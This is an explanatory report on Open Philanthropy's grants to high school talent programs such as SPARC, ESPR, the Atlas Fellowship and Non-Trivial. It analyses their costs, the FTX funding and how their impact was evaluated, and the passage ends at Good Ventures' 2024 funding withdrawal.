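# Open Philanthropy's funding of high school talent programs, including the Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial

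## Why a funder concerned with catastrophic risk paid for programs for teenagers

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spent most of a decade funding camps, scholarships and courses for gifted high school students. The programs taught subjects such as mathematics, probability and debate, and introduced students to large global problems, including risks from advanced AI. The Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial both started around 2022. Atlas offered large scholarships and an expensive residential summer program, and closed in 2023. Non-Trivial ran online at much lower cost and later lost its main funder.

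The interest in teenagers came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Longtermists therefore give great weight to global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could kill or harm people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI. A funder can pay for work on these risks directly, for example by supporting a laboratory. It can also pay to increase the number and skill of the people who do such work. Open Philanthropy calls this second approach capacity building, and it included the camps for teenagers.

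### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff and relies on its partners' research. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, and only about $4 million in other areas. Tuna also chaired both of the boards listed in Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, and Moskovitz sat on both.

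This arrangement is why Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants rather than making them itself. After it conditionally approved a grant, a grants team collected the paperwork, and Open Philanthropy submitted a formal recommendation to an outside partner, often Good Ventures. The partner did its own legal checks, gave final approval and sent the money. That last stage typically took about a month, though a complicated grant could need six months or more. Of the roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, over 98% went through, and the few exceptions lapsed or were delayed at the grantee's request.

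For most of 2022, a second large funder, the Future Fund, had similar ideas. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) described a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, where he looked into its first grants to camps for teenagers, and he described the new fund's work as "highly continuous" with his old employer's. By the end of June, the team had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) listed $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, $1 million to launch Non-Trivial, and $300,000 for Ray Amjad to set up an organization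 that would search the world for top young students.

The FTX Future Fund did not last the year. Its whole team resigned on November 10, as FTX failed. In a letter quoted by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

### The 2021 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy had supported camps since 2016, but its staff gave their fullest account of the reasoning in July 2021, when Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel invited applications from people who wanted to start new ones. In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, Bergal and Zabel (2021) said they wanted to enlarge the pool of talent available for longtermist work. They sought programs to reach people aged 15 to 25 with unusual gifts in science, mathematics, economics, philosophy, writing, speaking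 or debate. The careers they had in mind included AI alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), work on the dangers of synthetic biology, and senior national security posts. In the version of the call on its own website, Open Philanthropy described the same young people as promising for their ability to reduce global catastrophic risks "or otherwise improve the long-term future."

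The programs were to cover EA, longtermism, catastrophic risks, or rationality, which in this community means deliberately practicing good judgment by estimating probabilities, noticing one's own biases, and betting on one's beliefs. Bergal and Zabel also wanted students to spend time with people who already worked on these problems, and suggested Oxford, Berkeley and Stanford as sites because such people were available to teach there. They called this contact important to a program's success but did not argue the point at length. A survey that Open Philanthropy had just run gives it some support. Respondents named EA groups more often than anything else when asked what had most increased their expected impact. By one measure, though, 65 to 75% of the groups' impact came from groups at universities, so this evidence is mostly about undergraduates.

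The argument for starting before university came from the same survey. Open Philanthropy had questioned about 200 people whom its advisers considered capable of good longtermist work. Most had recently made career changes that Open Philanthropy thought were for the better. Respondents had first come across EA or related ideas at an average age of 20, and about a quarter had done so by 18. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age. They often explained that they could then have planned their time at university better, starting with their choice of major.

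This is fairly weak evidence, because nearly everyone in the sample had already ended up roughly where Open Philanthropy hoped people would. Someone who heard about EA at 16 and wasn't interested was unlikely to receive the questionnaire, so we can't use the answers to estimate what fraction of 16-year-olds would take an interest, or how many of those would have found the ideas by themselves four years later. Bergal and Zabel also gave the more general reason that young people have fewer commitments and are more open to new ideas, though they labeled this a guess. They acknowledged that some other high school outreach projects had reported less success, but thought those projects had recruited too broadly to be much evidence about programs that selected hard for ability.

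They especially encouraged ideas that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year, including people who lived far from any EA community. They invited proposals with annual budgets in the millions of dollars, though they advised newcomers to begin with a small pilot. One program probably could not have met all of these wishes. Students at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad are scarce, and so is time with working researchers, so a program for ten thousand people would have to lower its admission standards and limit how much time each student spent with researchers.

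The call's hypothetical examples included a free two-week school in Oxford for talented high school students, with a more openly longtermist curriculum than existing camps had, and a program for undergraduates that paired a week in Berkeley with a $20,000 merit scholarship. Bergal and Zabel warned that scholarships of that size could attract applicants who cared only about the money, and suggested using essays and interviews to screen them out. They also called the area sensitive, since a badly run program could give young people harmful experiences, and asked for staff who knew how to present new ideas to young people while respecting their intellectual autonomy.

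A year later the constraint was a shortage of good applicants. In *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, Rose (2022) counted 94 applications, about 24 of which had no apparent connection to EA or longtermism. Open Philanthropy had funded 25 of the remaining 70, for more than $5 million in total. Only some of these projects were for teenagers. One was the Eon Essay Contest, in which students of high school age and above could win scholarship money for writing about *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

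### The camps that served as models

Bergal and Zabel pointed applicants to two existing camps. The older, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), first ran in 2012. *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists its founders as Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang, a group of AI researchers and safety advocates. Each summer they invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students for two weeks. In 2016 and 2017 the camp held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, alongside sessions on cognitive biases and social skills. Instructors also taught the core ideas of EA, but Zhang told Davey that "we don't push the students to become EA." A former participant gave a slightly different account of the camp's origins in the LessWrong post *SPARC applications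 are now live*. People around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, had started it "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA," the alumnus wrote, and its focus had since widened.

SPARC's whole budget for 2015 was about $90,000, and all the main organizers except Salamon worked unpaid. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $304,000 over two years, partly for a logistics manager who would free Christiano, Steinhardt and the others for their other work. Open Philanthropy's staff conceded that they could hardly assess the camp's impact because it was so new and its students were so young. They relied on their high opinion of the instructors and the students' evident talent, and wrote that they were "especially interested in the possibility" that SPARC would make students more aware of EA and of risks from AI. Open Philanthropy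 renewed its support in 2018 with $560,000 over two years. A further $700,000 followed in August 2022, and by then, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, the hope was that students might go on to work on projects related to EA and longtermism.

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) started in 2016 as a pilot called EuroSPARC, with eight days of classes, roughly 20 students and 10 instructors. Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 for it within a grant of just over $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR (*Center for Applied Rationality General Support*), and judged that the pilot would probably not happen that year otherwise. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standards, but made the larger grant mainly because it believed that CFAR was already drawing talented people into work on AI risk and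 wanted more of this "pipeline-building." In 2017 the camp grew to two weeks and about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy recommended $340,000 over two years, expecting ESPR to orient students toward problems that Open Philanthropy considered important (*Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*).

ESPR then separated from CFAR, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $510,000 over two years. Its next recommendation was for $4,715,000, more than four times the total it had recommended for the camp until then, to fund summer programs for students aged 16 to 20 and a residency for alumni in London.

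SPARC and ESPR taught EA as one subject among many, but the Apollo Fellowship's public description said the camp would "focus on concepts related to effective altruism." Rose's list of its topics included AI, existential risk and utilitarianism. Jason Xiao and Sam Huang ran the camp in summer 2022 for competitive debaters in high school or their first year of college, and Open Philanthropy supported it with four grants totaling about $322,000. Debaters must learn to argue for positions they may not hold, which makes them a natural audience for unfamiliar moral arguments. Open Philanthropy's *Victory Briefs Institute — Effective Altruism Curriculum for Debaters* describes another grant for debaters, $95,000 recommended in May 2022 for an EA curriculum, scholarships and guest speakers at an established summer debate camp. Open Philanthropy added $40,500 in April 2023.

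The grants to SPARC, ESPR and the debate camps described here total about $7.7 million, and a single grant to ESPR makes up well over half of that. Open Philanthropy's staff filed these grants under capacity building, together with research reviews, university clubs and web forums, and kept no separate category for teenagers, so the figure should not be taken as its total for high school programs.

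### From selection to career

A program could reduce catastrophic risk only if it found unusually able students, it changed what they chose to work on, and the change lasted until they had careers. For a 16-year-old, that meant lasting through the end of school, a university degree and probably a first job.

The cost of each changed career depends heavily on the later steps. The 2017 grant to ESPR works out at $4,250 per place if it covered the full cost of two summers with 40 students each. Suppose, for illustration, that the camp led one student in five to change plans, and that one in four of those stuck with the new plan into working life. The 80 students would then yield four careers at $85,000 each, which is little to pay for decades of somebody's work. If both fractions were half as large, the same grant would yield one career for $340,000. Nobody at Open Philanthropy could have known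 in 2017 which case was closer to the truth.

The camps were clearly good at finding able students, which is easy to do and to check using competition results and test scores. But selecting such strong students makes it harder to judge what the camps did for them. A teenager with an Olympiad medal will probably do something impressive with or without a summer camp, so a list of distinguished alumni is weak evidence of how much difference the camp made.

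Open Philanthropy relied mostly on hopes and testimony in judging whether the camps changed anyone's direction. Its grant descriptions often use "may" and "could," and when it recommended its own $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, it stated an intention, to help students "pursue highly impactful careers." The best direct evidence was that several respondents to the survey of 200 credited SPARC or ESPR with helping them. The new direction also has to be a good one, and Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about that before. In 2016 it counted in CFAR's favor that a CFAR summer program had recruited researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization. After it finished evaluating the institute's work, it placed substantially less value on those recruits.

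It takes longest to learn whether a change lasts. A student who was 16 at a camp in the summer of 2022 is about 20 at the end of 2026 and has probably not finished a degree. Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding SPARC before then. In August 2024 it recommended a final $180,000, which its *SPARC — General Support* describes as an "exit grant."

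## The Atlas Fellowship: large scholarships, a summer program and closure after two years

Jonas Vollmer and two co-founders started the Atlas Fellowship in spring 2022. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), they promised a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program to about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from any country. The scholarship was much larger than the $20,000 one that Open Philanthropy had suggested for undergraduates in 2021. The founders argued in the post that many of the world's problems lacked talented people to work on them, while talented teenagers spent their free time "rowing to get into Harvard."

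### The program

A separate branch in India offered about 20 students $12,000 each. Atlas also offered $1,000 and five books to each of 500 finalists, who had passed the early rounds without winning a fellowship. Fellows could apply to a $1 million fund for their own projects, and Atlas paid tutors to help them with college applications.

Atlas held each $50,000 award, minus tax, in a trust until the fellow turned 18. The fellow could then take a lump sum, or ask for part of the money each year and collect the rest after finishing an undergraduate degree. Yearly payments made a university less likely to cut the fellow's financial aid in response.

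The application had three stages and required no essays, according to Atlas's guide for people helping it recruit (Atlas Fellowship, 2022). Students spent up to an hour on short written questions, then three to five hours on longer ones, and Atlas interviewed those still under consideration. Atlas paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it admitted. When a reader objected that this would reward inflated praise, a founder replied that nominations only publicized the program and did not affect admissions.

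The questions tested reasoning more than polish. In one puzzle on Atlas's website, Brett has a certain gene, Darius lacks it, and nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Brett is studying Carmen's genes, and Carmen is studying Darius's. Is anyone with the gene studying someone without it? The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she is studying Darius, who lacks it, and if she doesn't, Brett, who has it, is studying her. Another question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music. Atlas also looked for evidence of ability outside the application, such as Olympiad medals, original research or an SAT score of at least 1500, but it encouraged students without these to try the problems.

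The summer program lasted 11 days. Students practiced Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from a few guessed quantities, and learned to adjust their confidence in a belief as evidence came in. They also discussed global poverty, economic history and risks from advanced AI. One 2022 fellow recalled looking for mispriced bets in prediction markets, experimenting with AI models and playing laser tag. Four fellows from the Perse, an English private school, said in *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project* that the course made them "think in ways we'd never done before."

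Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) reports that 111 fellows from 18 countries took part in five programs that year. Atlas's tax filing, which Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* reproduces, lists 106 students, in groups of 8 to 31. Four of the programs were in Berkeley and one was in the UK. It's hard to say how selective Atlas was. Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow* reports that 128 were chosen from more than 7,000 applicants, but Lumiere is a company that markets to ambitious high school students, and its figure matches neither of the other counts.

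### The second year

Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023. The announcement, again called *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023), gave no reason for the cut. The core classes covered reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling, integrity and "agency," meaning the habit of starting things without being told to. Machine learning, AI risk, climate change and ending poverty were electives, although Atlas had promised on its website a special focus on AI that year. After the camp, fellows could join eight-week group projects, such as studying deep learning with a tutor or modeling infectious diseases with a professor's help.

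The announcement also described a narrower aim than Open Philanthropy's goal of helping fellows into high-impact careers. Atlas's organizers wrote that they selected for intelligence, rationality and agency instead of agreement with their values, and designed the program for intellectual and entrepreneurial development "rather than things like career plan changes." These aims are compatible if students who learn to reason well tend to choose high-impact careers on their own. But Atlas could achieve its own aim without achieving Open Philanthropy's.

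Atlas ran three programs in Berkeley in 2023 for a total of 88 students, according to its tax filing for that year, as shown in Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*. It awarded scholarships to 99 fellows and smaller sums to 134 finalists.

### The grants and the FTX money

Open Philanthropy made its first recommendation, for $5 million, in March 2022. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a project of the charity group Effective Ventures. By the end of June, the FTX Future Fund had also promised $5 million. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.8 million in December for general support. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) dates the last recommendation, for $2 million, to April 2023. Open Philanthropy's three recommendations totaled $8.8 million, more than all the grants to SPARC, ESPR and the debate camps described above.

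At least half of the $5 million FTX grant seems to have been paid. In November 2023, during its bankruptcy, FTX asked a judge to approve a settlement in which the American arm of Effective Ventures would hand over more than $22.5 million in past donations, as Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. A commenter who had read the court papers wrote in *Habryka's quick takes*, a discussion thread on the EA Forum, that $2.5 million of this had been meant for Atlas. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* lists the whole $5 million as received by July 2022, but this is weaker evidence because it relies on the Future Fund's own list of grants, which doesn't show when or whether the money arrived.

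Effective Ventures' British and American charities then paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Zachary Robinson's *EV updates* (2023). Some of that was unspent FTX money, and the rest came from funds whose original donor had agreed to this use. Robinson did not name the donor, though Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. Another comment in the thread said that Atlas was not left short of money.

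These records don't show what happened to the other $2.5 million. The Future Fund may have shut down before paying it, or may have paid it through another channel.

### What a fellow cost

In February 2023, a critic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked why high school students needed $50,000 each. The critic had applied to Atlas without success, had attended SPARC, and was friends with many of the fellows. The post began with a sum of the awards on offer:

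100 × $50,000 + 20 × $12,000 + 500 × $1,000 + $1,000,000 = $6,740,000

The last item, the project fund, was the most Atlas might give out, so the total is what Atlas offered and could be more than it spent. But it leaves out instructors, travel and the venue. Allowing for these, the critic estimated that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, and pointed out that the same money could save more than 20 lives if it went to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

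The critic showed no working for that estimate, but Atlas's later tax filings allow a rough check. Atlas took in $11.5 million over 2022 and 2023, going by the revenue figures in Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, and had net assets of $0.8 million at the end. It had therefore spent or promised about $10.7 million. Expenses for 2023 were $4.5 million, which leaves $6.3 million for the first year, or about $59,000 for each of the 106 students in the filing. (The 2022 filing itself shows expenses of only $3.5 million. That is less than the cost of 100 scholarships, so Atlas probably entered many of them in its accounts later.)

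The cost may have been higher, because Effective Ventures could have paid some early bills directly. Grantable lists one grant from Effective Ventures' American arm to Atlas, for $3 million, which is $2 million less than Open Philanthropy first recommended. If Effective Ventures spent the remaining $2 million on the 2022 program, the cost rises to about $78,000 per student. The critic's estimate was probably somewhat high, but reasonable for someone without access to the accounts.

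Spending per student is easier to calculate for the second year, when Atlas spent about $51,000 for each student who came to Berkeley, even though it had cut the scholarship by four-fifths. Awards to students made up about $1 million of the $4.5 million total. The rest was roughly $39,000 per student, about nine times what Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to ESPR provided for each place. Part of this paid for things that a summer camp doesn't need, such as advising and projects during the rest of the year. But occupancy, mainly the cost of buildings, came to $1.1 million, or about $12,800 per student, more than the scholarship. Atlas earned back $364,000 in rent. The forum argument had been mostly about the size of the scholarships, which were no longer the main expense by the end of 2023.

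### Whether the scholarships needed to be so large

Several people defended the $50,000 by arguing that a few students will do far more good than the rest. One commenter reasoned that if one student in the top 1% for potential impact will do more good than ten from the top 5%, paying an extra $45,000 to attract that student is a bargain. The argument depends on the money changing who applies, and on an application being able to identify such students at 16, which nobody has shown.

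The critic guessed that a $25,000 scholarship would have drawn 80 to 90% of the same applicants. Doubling the award to $50,000 for 100 fellows costs an extra $2.5 million. If that brings in 10 to 20 fellows who would otherwise have stayed away, the extra cost is $125,000 to $250,000 for each of them. The gain from each is only the difference between that student and the next applicant in line, who would have received the place under the smaller award. The larger award is therefore defensible only if the students who hold out for $50,000 are much better than the runners-up. It's at least as plausible that the most curious teenagers would have come for the people they would meet, as they already did to SPARC and ESPR.

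One reply to the critic was that comparable fellowships for young people pay similar sums. The Thiel Fellowship gives $100,000 to people who want to start companies or other projects. But its recipients are generally older and need to support themselves while they work, whereas most Atlas fellows were still at school. In 2023 Atlas offered a $10,000 scholarship and still found 99 fellows, so it could fill its places for less. Atlas published no comparison of the two years, so it is unknown whether the second group was as strong as the first. The second round also benefited from a year's publicity and had more than a hundred former fellows who could recommend the program.

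The critic had heard from friends that many fellows came from families who could already pay for college. A commenter replied that this was a reason to offer more, because well-off students are harder to attract. A larger award may help recruitment, but on this reasoning the scholarship becomes a payment for attending, and it is odd to pay students $50,000 to attend an 11-day program that fellows described as among the best days of their lives.

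A better argument is that the money gave young people freedom. One commenter recalled selling dull corporate software and teaching math to pay for early research, and thought $50,000 at that age would have freed up that time. A fellow said the scholarship made it possible to spend a year abroad working at a promising company, perhaps unpaid, which their parents would not have funded even though they could afford full college fees. Other EA funders gave grants to individuals but wanted a definite project, which a teenager who is still exploring may not have.

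Atlas's rules did not fully fit this argument. Fellows were supposed to spend the money on academic expenses, and when someone asked why a grant meant to give freedom had that condition, the commenter who had made the argument conceded the point. Fellows also spent slowly. One wrote in the forum discussion that most had "barely dipped into" their scholarships. Atlas's accounts support this. At the end of 2023 it still owed $3.1 million in awards, about three times the value of the scholarships it granted that year, so much of the debt must have dated from 2022. It paid out another $688,000 in 2024. Money in reserve can still make someone more willing to turn down a safe job. But if most fellows needed little of it in the first year or two, Atlas could have paid a small sum at once and kept the rest for those who came back with a plan.

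The best information about fellows' finances is an informal poll by Vollmer, which one fellow reported on the forum. It asked who would benefit from a full scholarship to college, and 50 to 60 people responded. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and nine already had full scholarships. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or let them borrow less, and 23 said they could attend a better college if money were no concern. The fellow who reported the poll had a place at Cambridge but might have had to turn it down, and expected to borrow about $150,000 to attend a top university even with the Atlas award.

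The poll casts doubt on the idea that nearly all the fellows were rich, but it is less informative about whether the $50,000 was well spent. Around half of the fellows did not answer, and the critic objected that those who did had a reason to say yes if they thought a full scholarship might follow. Almost anyone with college costs, even someone from a comfortable family, could truthfully say that a full scholarship would let them borrow less. Vollmer also asked about a larger benefit than Atlas was providing, and did not ask about parents' income or what the fellows would have done without the award.

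Atlas did not answer the post, objecting to its leaked documents and personal accusations, so it never published its reasoning about the $50,000. The critic had also raised a possible conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's first grant. Open Philanthropy replied that its staff had followed its disclosure policy.

### Results and closure

Atlas published a few results from 2022 when it invited applications for the second year. More than 80% of fellows answered anonymous surveys, rating the program 9 out of 10 for both satisfaction and how likely they were to recommend it. The scores were the same several months later. The typical fellow also reported using the reasoning techniques about once a week, up from once a month before the camp. The organizer who wrote the announcement thought the experience had been "fairly transformative" for about 30% of fellows. Some had sped up their study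 of mathematics, machine learning or AI safety, and others had made lasting friends or found that adults took their arguments seriously for the first time.

The survey scores show that students enjoyed themselves and didn't regret it later, which matters for a program that flew minors across the world. They are poor evidence of anything more, because the fellows had received a free trip and, in most cases, $50,000, and were reporting on their own habits to the people who had taught them those habits. Atlas also had no comparison group, such as finalists who just missed a place. The 30% figure was one organizer's impression. If it is accurate, the program transformed about 33 students at roughly $200,000 each, using the lower estimate from the accounts. That count treats a new circle of friends the same as a new career.

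Fellows' accounts of the program are positive, but most come from Atlas's website, where the organizers chose which to publish. The most concrete is from a 2022 fellow who helped write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems and credited Atlas's AI classes with the inspiration. The proposal was part of a report for the United Nations disaster-risk office.

In November 2023, Atlas Fellowship posted a letter from Vollmer announcing that it would run no more programs. Vollmer had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year and no longer expected funders to pay for that. The accounts make this plausible. Atlas ended the year with $2.9 million in cash and $0.9 million in pledges, but after setting aside the scholarships it owed, it had less than a fifth of its 2023 spending left.

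Vollmer also wrote in the letter that the program had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped." Vollmer mentioned a thorough evaluation of the program's impact, but Atlas does not appear to have published it, and there is no sign of an independent one. That is a loss, because Open Philanthropy had described its December 2022 grant as support for "applied research" on how to run large talent searches and scholarships, and other funders could have used even discouraging findings. Without them, funders can't tell whether Atlas chose the wrong students, taught them the wrong things, or expected too much of an 11-day program.

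The remaining reason was that AI was advancing quickly, and Vollmer and other staff thought they could now do more good by working on AI safety themselves. Teaching teenagers produces results slowly, so anyone who came to expect dangerous AI within a few years had good reason to switch to safety work.

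## Non-Trivial and the loss of its main funder

Non-Trivial started a few months after Atlas, with support from the same two funders, and is still running. Its main program is an eight-week online fellowship in which people aged 14 to 20 each carry out a research project of their choice with help from a mentor. The founder, Peter McIntyre, had earlier set up the advising service and job board at 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice.

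### From lessons to research projects

In July 2022 Non-Trivial was only a website. McIntyre introduced it in *Announcing Non-Trivial, an EA learning platform for teenagers* as a set of free lessons, each taking five to ten minutes and broken up by quizzes. The first course covered some basic EA ideas, such as how much good a donation can do, why career choice matters, and how to weigh an unlikely large benefit against a likely small one. One lesson was titled "Most attempts to help don't work."

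A high school student who had taken longer EA courses found the lessons much easier to digest. Several adult readers doubted that gifted teenagers over about 15 would want material designed for their age group. One thought the compulsory quizzes might make students feel they were there to be judged by people who knew better. Non-Trivial replied that its users liked the quizzes more than anything else on the site.

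Six months later, McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* invited applications for an eight-week program with a $500 scholarship and up to $30,000 in prizes for the best projects. Applicants needed no background in EA. The short course later disappeared from the website, probably because students took it alone. McIntyre had acknowledged at the launch that some people most valued the community in longer EA programs. In 2024, fellows also rated their online chat group the most useful part of the fellowship, just ahead of question-and-answer sessions with speakers such as the philosopher Peter Singer and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

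The switch also gave students more freedom, since fellows pick their own problem, whereas the lessons had led everyone through the same arguments. The *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial* names projects including a forecasting model for dengue fever, a way to detect plant diseases and a technology for removing particles from the stratosphere after a disaster that blocks sunlight. EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* lists others on where to put bunkers for survivors of a nuclear war and how to secure advanced AI models. Non-Trivial revised its materials again in 2024, after reviewing whether participants were forming their own views.

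Applicants first solve puzzles in probability, logic and game theory. In 2024, Non-Trivial also began running a shorter program for finalists, which it now calls Research Foundations. It has since added a third level above the fellowship, where a few Research Scholars get continuing help with their research and careers.

The scholarship was still $500 in *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024), and had risen to $2,000 by July 2025. It has since become a prize. According to *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*, fellows can apply for $1,000 toward their projects, three Scholars receive $10,000 each, and the other Scholars receive at least $2,000. In November 2026 Scholarships360, a website that lists awards for students, was still advertising $2,000 for everyone selected. This listing is probably out of date, since Non-Trivial gave only $42,000 in scholarships that year,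 to the winners among its 125 graduating fellows.

### The grants and the cost of a fellow

Open Philanthropy first recommended funding for Non-Trivial in July 2022, with about $1,005,000 in general support. Open Philanthropy's *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023) records another $315,894 in May 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a further £1,019,088 (about $1.26 million) that October. An exit grant of $916,374 in April 2025 brought the total to $3.5 million, about 40% of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for Atlas.

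The amount that came from FTX is less clear. The Future Fund had listed a $1 million grant, but according to the EA Forum, Non-Trivial had received $1 million from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy combined by that July. Open Philanthropy's grant alone accounts for that total. McIntyre thanked both funders at the launch, so some FTX money had probably arrived, but the Future Fund may never have paid the full $1 million.

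A smaller grant came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that use EA's principles. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers* gives the amount as $394,000 and the date as October 2024. The date is doubtful because two months later McIntyre was still asking donors for about $360,000 to admit another 100 fellows, which looks like the same request. Besceli's *Marginal funding at EAIF* also puts the fund's total 2024 spending at $1.4 million, and this grant would have been more than a quarter of that. October may be when Non-Trivial applied.

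These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per fellow. Non-Trivial had 161 graduates in 2023 and 132 in 2024. Dividing Open Philanthropy's first three grants by that number gives:

$2,585,585 ÷ 293 ≈ $8,800

If FTX paid its $1 million in full, the figure rises to about $12,200. Both figures leave out other donors' contributions. They also include spending that benefited people other than the fellows, such as the original website and a program that 420 finalists completed in 2024. And they include money not yet spent at the end of 2024, when Non-Trivial had enough to operate through most of 2025. The true cost was therefore probably lower, unless other donors gave a great deal.

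Even $12,200 is less than a quarter of the roughly $51,000 per student that Atlas spent in 2023, and Atlas's first year cost more. Atlas would therefore have needed to change students' careers more than four times as often to be better value. This is possible, because 11 days of living with other students and instructors may affect a teenager more than eight weeks of video calls, but neither organization measured it.

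Atlas's scholarships and buildings explain more of the difference in cost than Non-Trivial's running online does. SPARC, which still brings its students to California, puts its costs at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, or at most $5,000 each. On these figures, a residential camp can cost less per student than Non-Trivial's online fellowship did. Non-Trivial's $500 scholarships came to only about $150,000 over both years, so most of its budget must have gone to other things, such as staff, software, publicity and sorting through tens of thousands of applications.

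Many of these costs hardly change with the number of fellows. Non-Trivial had aimed for 350 fellows in 2024, but canceled two of the three planned groups to focus on hiring, and then missed its hiring targets too. The $360,000 that McIntyre requested for 100 extra places is $3,600 each, much less than the average. A donor deciding whether to pay for those places should use the lower figure. The average was more relevant for Open Philanthropy, which had been paying for the whole organization.

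### What the 2024 results measure

By December 2024 Non-Trivial had received more than 35,000 applications, and about 300 fellows had graduated. McIntyre called the fellowship one of the most selective programs for teenagers in the world. But applying took much less effort than applying to a university and came with the chance of a scholarship, so the low acceptance rate is partly a result of good publicity.

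The fellows' average SAT score was 1560, compared with 1550 for Harvard students, and McIntyre reported that about 57% go on to an Ivy League university or one of the top ten in the *Times Higher Education* world rankings. Graduates in 2024 gave the fellowship 9.0 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, up from 8.5 a year earlier. They gave it 9.2 for helping them think about how to make a difference, and 7.5 for whether they expected to stay in touch with friends they had made.

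Some of these averages come from small samples. The SAT figure covers 98 fellows, about a third of all graduates. The university figure combines 67% of 48 fellows from 2023 with 43% of 37 from 2024, or about 48 people out of 85. The university figure excludes fellows who were still at school and any who did not answer, so McIntyre had no basis for applying it to all fellows.

Non-Trivial also surveyed 176 earlier fellows and 278 finalists from 2024 about what they had done since the program. Of these 454 alumni, 164 (36%) replied. Alumni who had achieved something had more reason to reply than those who had lost interest. If, for example, 30% of respondents had changed their career plans, the share among all 454 could be anywhere from 11% to 75%, depending on how many of the others had changed theirs. Non-Trivial didn't publish the share who credited it with changing their direction. The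 review mentions some impressive work by alumni, including a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and offers to share examples of people who thought the program had increased their impact.

The larger problem is that test scores and university places mostly reflect how Non-Trivial chose its fellows, which a higher response rate would not have changed. It selected them partly with puzzles that McIntyre described as "SAT-like," so they were likely to do well on the SAT anyway. The university places of the 2024 fellows are even weaker evidence of the program's effect. Their eight weeks of research began in July 2024, and most of those who had a place by the end of the year would have applied before then, so the program can't have helped them get in.

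Comparing fellows with finalists gives only weak evidence of the program's effect. Among those with a university place in 2024, 43% of fellows and 20% of finalists were going to an Ivy League or top-ten university. But Non-Trivial had tried to choose the stronger applicants as fellows, and the finalists' average SAT score was 25 points lower. Finalists had also completed a program of their own, so the comparison could not show how fellows would have done without any program. Only 20 finalists reported a university place, so if four more of them had been going to a top university, their share would have been 40%.

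Non-Trivial could have measured the fellowship's effect much better by using a lottery to choose among applicants near the cutoff. McIntyre wrote that there were many promising applicants it could not accept. The lottery's winners and losers would have been alike on average when the fellowship began, so later differences between them would have been good evidence of its effect. This would have cost little, though Non-Trivial would have had to keep in touch with the losers for several years.

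McIntyre wrote in the review that it was too early to assess the program's impact. In the meantime, Non-Trivial tracked whether it attracted exceptional students, whether they found the program valuable, and whether promising alumni gave it some of the credit. Non-Trivial had good evidence on the first two.

### Good Ventures withdraws

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" within the areas that Open Philanthropy covered. Together they made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and less than 10% of any one area. The announcement did not name them. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a later question on the EA Forum, noted that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list.

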